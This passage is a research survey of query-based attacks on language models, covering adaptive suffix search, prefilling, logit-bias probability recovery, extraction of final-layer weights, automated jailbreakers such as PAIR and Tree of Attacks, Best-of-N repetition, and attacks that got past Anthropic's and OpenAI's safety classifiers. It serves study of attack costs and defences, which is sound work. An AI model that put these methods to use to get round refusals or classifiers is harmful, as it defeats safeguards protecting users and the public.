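Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that such a search needs little feedback. They hand-wrote a prompt that set rules for the model's reply, inserted the harmful request, and added a 25-token suffix. Their program then changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix, queried the model, and kept the change if it made the wanted first word of the reply more likely. It repeated this up to 10,000 times, with up to 10 fresh starts. For difficult requests, it often started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, which they call self-transfer.

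They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

| Model | Prompt alone | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt adapted to it | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |

On Llama-2, random search without self-transfer succeeded 50% of the time, close to the 54% that earlier researchers had reported for GCG. But GCG did not use the hand-written prompt, so this doesn't show that gradients are worthless. The prompt also accounted for much of the success on the GPT models, though logprobs contributed there too, because the researchers had refined the GPT-4o prompt using the logprobs from one example.

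On the open-weight models, the search took fewer than 200 iterations for most requests with self-transfer, and fewer than 10% took 4,000. OpenAI's API returned only the top 20 logprobs, but the attacker could usually phrase the prompt so that the wanted word was among them. Noise was a greater problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the logprobs varied even at temperature zero, so a useless change could look helpful by chance.

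Anthropic's API returned no logprobs, so this search could not run on Claude. But the API let users write the opening words of the model's reply, a feature called prefilling. Combined with the prompt, prefilling succeeded on all 50 requests for every Claude model in the test, without any search. Claude 2.1 needed up to 100 attempts per request, and the judge wrongly counted some of its replies as harmful. The ranking of feedback leaves out controls such as prefilling, which can matter more than anything the API returns.

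### Querying with and without a surrogate

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) set the harder goal of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output an exact harmful string. Their attack replaces GCG's gradient with a surrogate, the open-weight model Mistral 7B. At each step, the attacker makes 8,192 variants of the best prompts so far, computes their loss on the surrogate, and evaluates only the 32 lowest-loss variants on the target.

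To compute the loss on the target, the attacker needs the probability of every token in the harmful string. OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs, which would rarely include these tokens. But the API also offered logit bias, which developers use to encourage or ban particular words by adding a chosen number to a token's logit. Adding b to the logit multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b. A bias of 5 raises a token's probability from 0.1% to about 12.9%, which may be enough to bring it into the top five. The attacker then converts the 12.9% to odds, divides by e^5 (about 148), and converts the result back to a probability, recovering the original 0.1%.

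The attack succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings with at most 10 cents of queries per string, and on 86.0% with 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. These rates depended heavily on the starting point, a prompt that repeated the wanted string as often as it would fit. That prompt alone worked for 28% of the strings, and when Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20. When they tried the successful prompts again, about 90% still worked.

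The surrogate was useful only when combined with queries. In a test on the open-weight Vicuna models, suffixes optimised with GCG on the 13B version never made the 7B version produce the exact string. The combined attack used the same surrogate and succeeded 38.8% of the time, although it used far more queries than the attack on GPT-3.5.

Hayase and colleagues also tested a version of the attack without a surrogate. It tries one random replacement at each position of the suffix, finds the position where the loss falls most, and tests more replacements there. On Vicuna 7B it did about 30% better than the original GCG, which uses gradients. GCG with the same improvement needed about half as many queries as the original, so on this task knowing the gradient reduced the number of queries by less than a factor of two.

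A surrogate-free attack also worked on OpenAI's moderation service. The service returned a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and the attacker searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of the scores. One 20-token suffix, optimised on 20 harmful strings, got 99.2% of the other 554 strings in the collection past every flag. The search took 2,000 requests, each of which could contain 32 texts. About a third of the strings had passed without any suffix, so the suffix improved the pass rate by much less than 99.2 percentage points. Without the scores, the attacker would have had only the flags to work with, much like Lowd and Meek's spammer, who could see only whether the filter blocked a message.

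### Turning answers into parameters

The attacks so far use each answer to improve a prompt. An attacker can also use answers to work out the model's parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to models hosted by Amazon and BigML, two companies that trained classifiers for customers and served them through an API. One common type, logistic regression, returns a probability p that satisfies

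log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β

where the x's are the features the attacker sends and the w's and β are unknown. Every query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to find all d + 1 unknowns. With two features, suppose that the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119. The left-hand side is then −1, 1 and −2, so β = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1.

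Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts, then copied them through the public interface. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. When the API returned only labels, they could still build copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, partly by extending Lowd and Meek's method, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

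A language model has far too many layers for this. But its last step is still linear, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used that to extract the final layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, g, where h is called the hidden size. The final layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns. The model computes

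logits = W · g

and then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. In LLaMA 7B, for instance, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

A prompt therefore produces l logits, but they can vary in only h independent ways. For example, a tiny model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2 might have a final layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). One prompt gives g = (1, 0) and the logits (1, 0, 1, 1). A second gives g = (0, 1) and the logits (0, 1, 1, −1). If a third gives g = (2, 3), its logits are (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every other list the attacker collects will also be a combination of the first two, so all the outputs lie in a two-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space.

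To find the hidden size h of a real model, the attacker collects a list of logits for each of more than h random prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. Rounding errors make this count inexact, so the attacker computes the lists' singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and counts those that come before a sudden drop almost to zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

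The same calculation gives the attacker W·G, where W is the final layer and G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. The attacker can't remove G because a model with final layer W·G, and earlier layers adjusted to cancel G, would give exactly the same answers.

No commercial API returned all the logits, so Carlini and colleagues used logit bias as well. They raised four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, and learned four logits per query. The costs for OpenAI's models were:

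| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five sizes were right. The researchers did not extract the final layers of the last three models, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the sizes of the last two.

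This leaks only a small share of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. An attacker who wants the gradient for a suffix also needs all the other layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would make the number look larger. From this they inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each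 token. That is a much looser guess, because models of the same width can differ in depth and design.

The subspace may be more useful to an attacker than the size. It differs from model to model, so it works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if the logits for a prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes as well, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. An attacker could use this to detect some of the unannounced updates that make earlier observations out of date, or to identify the open-weight model a company is serving under its own name.

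### What providers changed

Before these extraction attacks, around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the prompt, according to Hayase and colleagues. Those logprobs had let an attacker compute the loss of a whole string directly. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting which logprobs the API returned, so an attacker could no longer push a token into the top five and read its logprob.

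This change ended the efficient version of the attack by Hayase and colleagues, but random search on one word still worked because it had never used logit bias. The change did not fully hide the other logprobs either. An attacker can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, much as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest one. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit with their best method of this kind, about 15 times as many as with the top five logprobs. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's API as open to this approach, and used logprobs to try to recover hidden prompts.

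Providers have differed in the feedback their APIs give. *PAL* (2024) found that in early 2024 Cohere returned full logprobs through one of its APIs, OpenAI returned the top five and allowed logit bias, and Anthropic offered neither logprobs nor logit bias.

As of 2026, what an OpenAI customer sees depends on the model. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its older chat interface, lists models up to GPT-6 Astra and warns that some models, especially newer reasoning models, may not support every setting. An unofficial parameter list, *openai chat completions*, gives a maximum of 20 top logprobs and marks both logprobs and logit bias as unavailable for reasoning models. If the list is accurate, the 2024 attacks would not work without changes on those models.

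The text that reasoning models generate while working towards an answer is another possible kind of feedback. A full record of it might show an attacker which part of a prompt led to a refusal. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the API does not expose this text. Customers can request a summary and see how many tokens the reasoning took. Some can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form, to send back with the next request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can read the reasoning in full, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can include it in the responses of an API they build for the model.

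Fine-tuning services can also reveal information about a model, because the training losses they report depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the customer's text.

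## How many queries do automated jailbreaks need?

An attacker who sees only text can't track how the probability of a wanted word changes from one prompt to the next. But a written reply contains more than one bit of information. It may give a reason for refusing, answer a harmless version of the request, or comply too vaguely to be useful. Anyone who understands the reply can use it to write a better prompt, and since 2023 researchers have used a second language model to do this. Such attacks often get an answer within ten or twenty queries, while Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed more than 100,000 test emails. However, an automated attack has needed hundreds of thousands of queries against some of the safety classifiers that guard chatbots.

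### A model that writes the prompts

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a method called PAIR, which repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model, instructed to get a particular harmful request answered, writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply fulfils the request.
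4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the reply and the verdict and writes a new prompt.

The attacker model's context includes all its earlier attempts, but the target receives only the current prompt. Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 of these exchanges for each request and stopped each one after three prompts, so an attack used at most 90 queries. They found that many short exchanges generally worked better than a few long ones. This suggests that much of PAIR's success came from trying varied openings, since three prompts allow only two revisions.

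They tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests. The average number of queries they report covers successful attacks only. To include the failures, we can add 90 queries for each failed request and divide the total by the number of successes:

| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, without failures | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
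| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

Claude Instant looks easier to attack than GPT-4 Turbo if judged by the published average number of queries per success, although PAIR succeeded against Claude Instant on only three requests. "Twenty queries" therefore fairly describes a typical success, but not how many queries an attacker should expect to need.

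The choice of judge also affects these numbers. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, because it rarely mistook harmless replies for jailbreaks. In a comparison with human experts, it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies and missed 47% of jailbreaks. PAIR's true success rates on the weaker targets may therefore be higher than the table shows, while a few false alarms could explain the successes on Llama-2 and Claude Instant.

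*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) added two steps to PAIR. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt instead of one, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them. The attack then keeps only the prompts whose replies scored highest. On GPT-4, this succeeded for 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded for 60% of the same requests with an average of 37.7.

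Each addition had a separate effect. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variation per round, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they kept the variations but stopped discarding any, the attack succeeded almost as often but used nearly twice as many queries. Like the surrogate in the attack by Hayase and colleagues, the evaluator saves queries by testing candidates where the provider can't see or charge for them. Published counts include only queries to the target, not calls to the attacker model or the evaluator.

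### Replacing queries with prior knowledge

Newer methods use fewer queries mostly because the attacker uses more information to guide the search. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It uses the activations of an open-weight surrogate model to estimate which words contribute most to a refusal, then has the attacker model rewrite only the passages that contain those words. Most fuzzing attacks change a prompt at random places instead.

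*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* reports that its fuzzing attack had an average success rate of 64% within 10 queries and 92% within 25 on six small open-weight models. With 25 queries, PAIR averaged 62% and Tree of Attacks 64%. GCG never exceeded 3% with 25 queries, as expected of a method that normally evaluates 512 candidates in a single step. On GPT-4o, the fuzzing attack succeeded for 84% of requests within 25 queries. Success rates rose more slowly when the researchers chose the passages at random.

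*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) improves the judge instead. The judge estimates the probability that the reply engages with the request, and rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. If the target has started to comply but its reply lacks detail, the attacker model works on getting more detail. If the target still refuses, or the score stops improving, the attacker model switches to another approach from a short list. All of this information comes from the target's text, so the improvement comes from how the attacker interprets that text.

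With ten queries per request, this attack had an average success rate of 89.8% on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on two sets of 100 requests. Among closed models, it succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, 66% to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% to Claude Haiku 5.5, an average of 54.3%. All three are among their providers' small models, and Tan and colleagues did not test the flagships.

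Extra queries helped most where the attack succeeded least often. On one of the two sets, raising the limit from 10 queries to 40 increased the average success rate on the open-weight models only slightly, from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the success rate rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40.

Tan and colleagues also ran PAIR and Tree of Attacks on the same set of requests, with a limit of ten queries. PAIR averaged a 58.8% success rate on the open-weight models, and Tree of Attacks averaged 72.6%. This comparison is fairer than one between separate papers, but it counts the first ten queries of longer runs, and someone with only ten queries might have set up either method differently.

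In another experiment, they replaced Mixtral, the model that wrote the prompts, with the older Vicuna-13B, and kept the target, the requests and the limit of ten queries the same. The success rate of Tree of Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, and PAIR's fell from 57% to 37%. The rate for their own method fell only from 86% to 78%, probably because its judge and list of approaches made up for some of what the weaker model lacked. The number of queries an attack needs can therefore depend heavily on the model that writes the prompts, even when the attacker's knowledge of the target stays the same.

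An attacker can also start from published jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) collected 70 of them and treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides coins between trying new slot machines with unknown payout rates and playing the best one so far. Each jailbreak is a machine, and each query is a coin.

Trying every jailbreak on all 9,036 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries. The bandit algorithms instead send each request once, with one jailbreak, and gradually favour the jailbreaks that work. Shukla and colleagues then used the learned preferences to choose jailbreaks for 1,239 new requests. With up to five jailbreaks per request, the success rate averaged 97% across 15 open-weight models.

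The practice queries and five tries for each new request add up to about 15,200 queries, or 12 per new request. That is a small number for an attacker with a thousand requests, but an attacker with only one would still need all the practice queries. The 97% success rate is partly due to the requests themselves, since the models answered about 44% of them without any jailbreak.

Learning about the particular target raised success rates a lot on some models. One of the jailbreaks that did best across all models worked on only 6% of requests to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, while a bandit algorithm trained against that model reached 49% with a single try per request. In a small test on the closed model Grok, preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time.

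### Asking again

The simplest automated attack ignores the replies and keeps trying until one try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of tries is 1/p, so a 5% chance means 20 tries on average. At that rate, about half of attacks succeed within 14 tries, but about one in twenty still hasn't succeeded after 58.

A researcher who has already collected M replies to a request, k of them successful, can estimate how many queries the attack needs without running it again. If the replies are put in random order, the expected position of the first success is (M + 1)/(k + 1). With 99 replies and 4 successes, that is 20. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this measure and reports the median over requests with at least one success, so the figure again excludes requests for which every attempt failed.

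These calculations require tries that differ. Sending the same prompt a hundred times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* explains that the attacker must vary the prompt at random, or the target or its defence must behave randomly. The paper recommends checking this by counting the different replies.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measures how often an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. The researchers repeatedly sent each of 100 undisguised harmful requests to models that chose their words with some randomness, and counted a request as answered if any try succeeded.

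| Target | 5 tries | 15 tries | 36 tries | 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Of the requests to Llama 3, 16% succeeded within five tries and 27% within 80. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the first figure would imply a chance of 3.4%, and 94% of requests would succeed within 80 tries. The chance must therefore be fairly high for some requests and almost zero for others.

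Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made the tries more varied by randomly altering the characters of the prompt each time. For many models, they found that the success rate after N tries per request, ASR, roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are numbers fitted to each model. They could then forecast the success rate from a tenth of the tries.

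An invented example shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of easy, hard and very hard requests, with a chance of success per try of 50%, 1% and 0.01%. After 10 tries each, the attacker expects answers to 37% of all requests, and after 100 tries 55%. The negative logarithms of these rates are 1.01 and 0.60, so the tenfold increase in tries multiplied the left-hand side of the formula by about 0.6. This gives b = 0.22 and a = 1.69. Another factor of 0.6 for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the last column:

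| Tries per request | Expected success rate | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | used for the fit |
| 100 | 55% | used for the fit |
| 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 81% |

The forecast for 1,000 tries is almost exactly right, although no individual request follows a power law. Easy requests succeed earlier than hard ones, and their combined success rate happens to follow the predicted curve. But by 10,000 tries, only the very hard requests are left, and the success rate rises faster than the formula predicts.

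*Escaping Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes the published results, finding that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Another group had reported that growth becomes exponential after enough tries, but the paper suggests that this may be due to the limited size of the datasets rather than a change in the underlying law. Hughes and colleagues had noticed that the success rate on GPT-4o seemed to rise faster than their formula predicted.

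The forecast can also be too high. If the very hard requests in the example never succeed, the first 100 tries look almost the same, with success rates of 36% and 54%. The success rate then levels off at 67%, but the fitted formula predicts about 80% after 10,000 tries. Because the formula always approaches 100%, anyone who uses it assumes that every request will eventually succeed, and a safety test may be trying to find out whether that is true.

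The judge's errors matter more as the number of tries grows. A judge that mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a successful jailbreak will report at least one success in 63% of cases where the target has refused 1,000 times. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that a judge with fewer false positives could show more accurately how the curve continues.

### One bit from a safety classifier

When a safety classifier blocks a prompt, an attacker model gets little information about how to improve it, because most prompts near a forbidden question get the same response. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked two commercial classifiers under these conditions in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

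The targets were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5's input classifier. The tests, run in November 2025, used questions about biological misuse. The program had to find a prefix, or string placed before the question, that would stop the classifier from flagging the exchange. Each query returned only whether the classifier had flagged the exchange. The search moved from easier versions of the task to harder ones and kept changes that got more test cases past the classifier.

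Finding a prefix took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. Both searches cost 50 cents or less per 1,000 queries.

Davies and colleagues then tried the prefixes on questions that the search had not used. They scored the answers with a rubric, a list of the technical details that a harmful answer would contain. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. Averages leave out empty replies:

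| Target | Average score | Best score within 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The figures don't show which company's classifier was better, because the two sets of questions were different. A score of 25.5% means that the answers contained about a quarter of the content in the rubric. It isn't an attack success rate, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the questions received complete answers.

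Only the part of the attack aimed at the classifiers was automated. Claude and GPT-5 had also been trained to refuse such questions, and Davies and colleagues got past that training with a simple jailbreak found by hand. They ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many flagged queries long before the search finished. Developing the method took months, and the published description leaves out details needed to make it work against real systems.

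Participants in an earlier public challenge attacked a version of Anthropic's classifiers for about 3,700 hours, over more than 300,000 chat interactions, and found one jailbreak that worked on all the test questions. The number of attempts was of the same order of magnitude as the program's, though people could choose their prompts and learn from the text of the replies.

### Why the counts differ so much

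The table lists these results beside Lowd and Meek's. "Within 10" means the attacker could send at most ten queries for each request.

| Attack | Target | Feedback | Prior knowledge | What counts as success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Two linear spam filters | Blocked or not | 23,000 words, one blocked message and one that passes | One message passes with few changes | Median 119,000 or 261,000 |
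| PAIR (Chao and colleagues), 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Text | Attacker model | One request answered | 23.7 per success, for the 48% that succeeded |
| Tree of Attacks (Mehrotra and colleagues), 2023 | GPT-4 | Text | Attacker model and evaluator | One request answered | 28.8 on average, 90% success |
| *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, 2026 | GPT-4o | Text | Attacker model and an open-weight surrogate | One request answered | Within 25, 84% success |
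| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Five small open-weight models | Text | Attacker model, detailed judge, list of approaches | One request answered | Within 10, 89.8% success |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Three small closed models | Text | The same | One request answered | Within 10, 54.3% success |
| Shukla and colleagues, 2026 | 15 open-weight models | Text, judged as success or failure | 70 published jailbreaks | One request answered | Within 5, after 9,036 for practice, up to 97% success |
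| Davies and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic's classifiers | Flagged or not | Human-found jailbreak for the main model | One prefix works on new questions | 660,000 |
| Davies and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5's input classifier | Flagged or not | Human-found jailbreak for the main model | One prefix works on new questions | 800,000 |

Much of the difference comes from knowledge that was not part of the old theory. Lowd and Meek's spammer had a list of words but did not know which ones would look innocent. An attacker model has learned from a large amount of text how people make requests, disguise them and give reasons for them, and its instructions contain examples of what tends to work. Its first prompt may therefore be close to one that succeeds. Lowd and Meek had expected that an attacker who knew something about email would have this kind of advantage.

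The number of queries also depends on the kind of defence. A chatbot has to use the same weights to help users and to refuse some requests, while a dedicated classifier only has to decide whether to block. In the attack by Davies and colleagues, refusal training and classifiers protected the same answers. A simple jailbreak found by humans got past the refusal training, but getting past the classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries.

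The same program needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier that Davies and colleagues had made by giving instructions to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. This classifier also gave one bit of feedback per query, so the feedback alone can't explain why Anthropic's classifiers took more than 20 times as many queries. Knowing how to search also mattered. In their experiment, random prefixes never succeeded against the simple classifier, and removing one of the program's two main components made it take five times as long on average.

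A universal attack also has to do more than PAIR, which can use whatever framing suits one request and start again for the next. A universal prefix has to work in front of questions that the attacker hasn't written yet, but the attacker has to search for it only once. Spread over 1,000 questions, 660,000 queries come to 660 per question. We can't tell how many of the 660,000 queries were needed to make the prefix universal, though. Davies and colleagues found that a search on a single question was enough to produce a prefix that worked on many others.

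### Comparisons that don't hold

Chao and colleagues list about 256,000 queries for GCG, compared with ten for PAIR on Vicuna. The GCG figure counts all the queries they allotted it for each request, even if it succeeded sooner. GCG runs all of these queries on the attacker's own copy of the model.

The same attack can also have very different success rates in different studies. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Tree of Attacks succeeded for 94% of requests on GPT-4o, but in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* it succeeded for 36% with a limit of 80 queries. The two studies used different requests and different judges, and GPT-4o may have changed in between. The gap is larger than most improvements that new methods claim over old ones.

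The same data can give different success rates depending on how success is defined. An attack that works on 5% of independent tries has a success rate of 5% averaged over all tries, but 92% if one success in 50 tries is enough. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* therefore gives similar attacks the same query limit and the same definition of success.

It is not always clear what counts as one query either. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that spread a request over several turns of a conversation to lead the target towards the forbidden answer. A paper may count the conversation as one attempt, although the provider receives every message in it.

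Results without a safety classifier are weak evidence about systems that have one. When Tan and colleagues used Llama Guard to check the final replies from Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of their attack fell from 86% to 28%. But they added the filter after the search had finished, so the attack could not adapt to it. Mehrotra and colleagues ran their attack, Tree of Attacks, with Llama Guard already in place, and it still had a high success rate with fewer than 50 queries.

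## Do attacks built on open-weight models work on closed ones?

An attacker can do the whole search on an open-weight model and send the closed model only the finished text. This takes one query per request and gives the provider little to detect. The attack works only if it transfers to the closed model, and published transfer rates to closed language models range from 0% to 90% even when the attacker uses a single suffix.

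### Copying a classifier from its labels

The precedent comes from image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a network on them without revealing the network's design or parameters. Each query returned only a label.

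The attacker needs labelled images to train a surrogate, and random noise turned out to be useless for this. Papernot and colleagues started with a small set of digits, had MetaMind label them, and trained a first surrogate. They then made a new image from each old one:

new x = x + λ · sign(gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x)

where λ is the size of the step. The new images show how the target's answers change in the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive. The researchers had MetaMind label these images too, retrained the surrogate on the doubled set, and repeated the process for six rounds.

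This took 6,400 queries when the researchers started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate recognised 67% of test digits, compared with 95% for the target. But when the researchers followed the surrogate's gradient to alter 10,000 test images, the target misclassified 78.7% of them. When they started from 150 digits of the standard test set instead, it misclassified 84.2%. A surrogate can therefore help an attacker even if it classifies poorly, as Šrndić and Laskov had found with PDFrate.

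The same attack worked on classifiers that the researchers had trained through services run by Amazon and Google. The table gives the share of altered images that each target misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network as surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression as surrogate | Google, neural network as surrogate | Google, logistic regression as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
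| 2,000, chosen more economically | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These were easy targets in some ways. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large change that still left the digits readable to people. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google meant this service for models trained on a customer's own data, unlike its image-recognition service, whose model Google had trained itself. The targets therefore had only ten classes to tell apart, and anyone could download similar images.

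Even on images of digits, how often attacks transferred depended heavily on the pair of models. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five models of each of several types on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the altered images made on one logistic regression also fooled another, but between neural networks the rate was sometimes as low as 49%. Transfer between different types of model also varied. A support vector machine misclassified 91.4% of the images made on a logistic regression, while the neural network misclassified at most 38.3% of the images made on any other type, and in one case 0.8%.

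*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) finds that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. The Amazon and Google results fit this. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a type that Papernot and colleagues considered unable to resist such attacks. With only 800 queries, the simpler surrogate did better against both targets. A high transfer rate may therefore be due more to a weak target than to a good surrogate.

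### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

For a chatbot, the attacker can download a surrogate instead of training one. Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They optimised the suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 388 others. GCG adds up the models' losses, so it chooses substitutions by their effect on all the models combined.

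| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Each of these in turn, until one worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

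Adding Guanaco greatly raised the success rate on Claude 1 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Some of these differences may be luck, because each row used only one or two suffixes. Joining the suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer text and replied with a request for clarification.

Improving the attack on the surrogates did not always improve it on the closed models. In the first half of the search, the loss on the surrogates fell and the rate of transfer to the closed models rose. Later the loss levelled off and the transfer rate began to fall, which suggests that the suffix was fitting peculiarities of the surrogates.

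Zou and colleagues thought the attacks might have succeeded so often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. If they were right, the low rate on Claude 2 doesn't show that it was more secure, because the attacker may have lacked a surrogate trained on Claude's replies.

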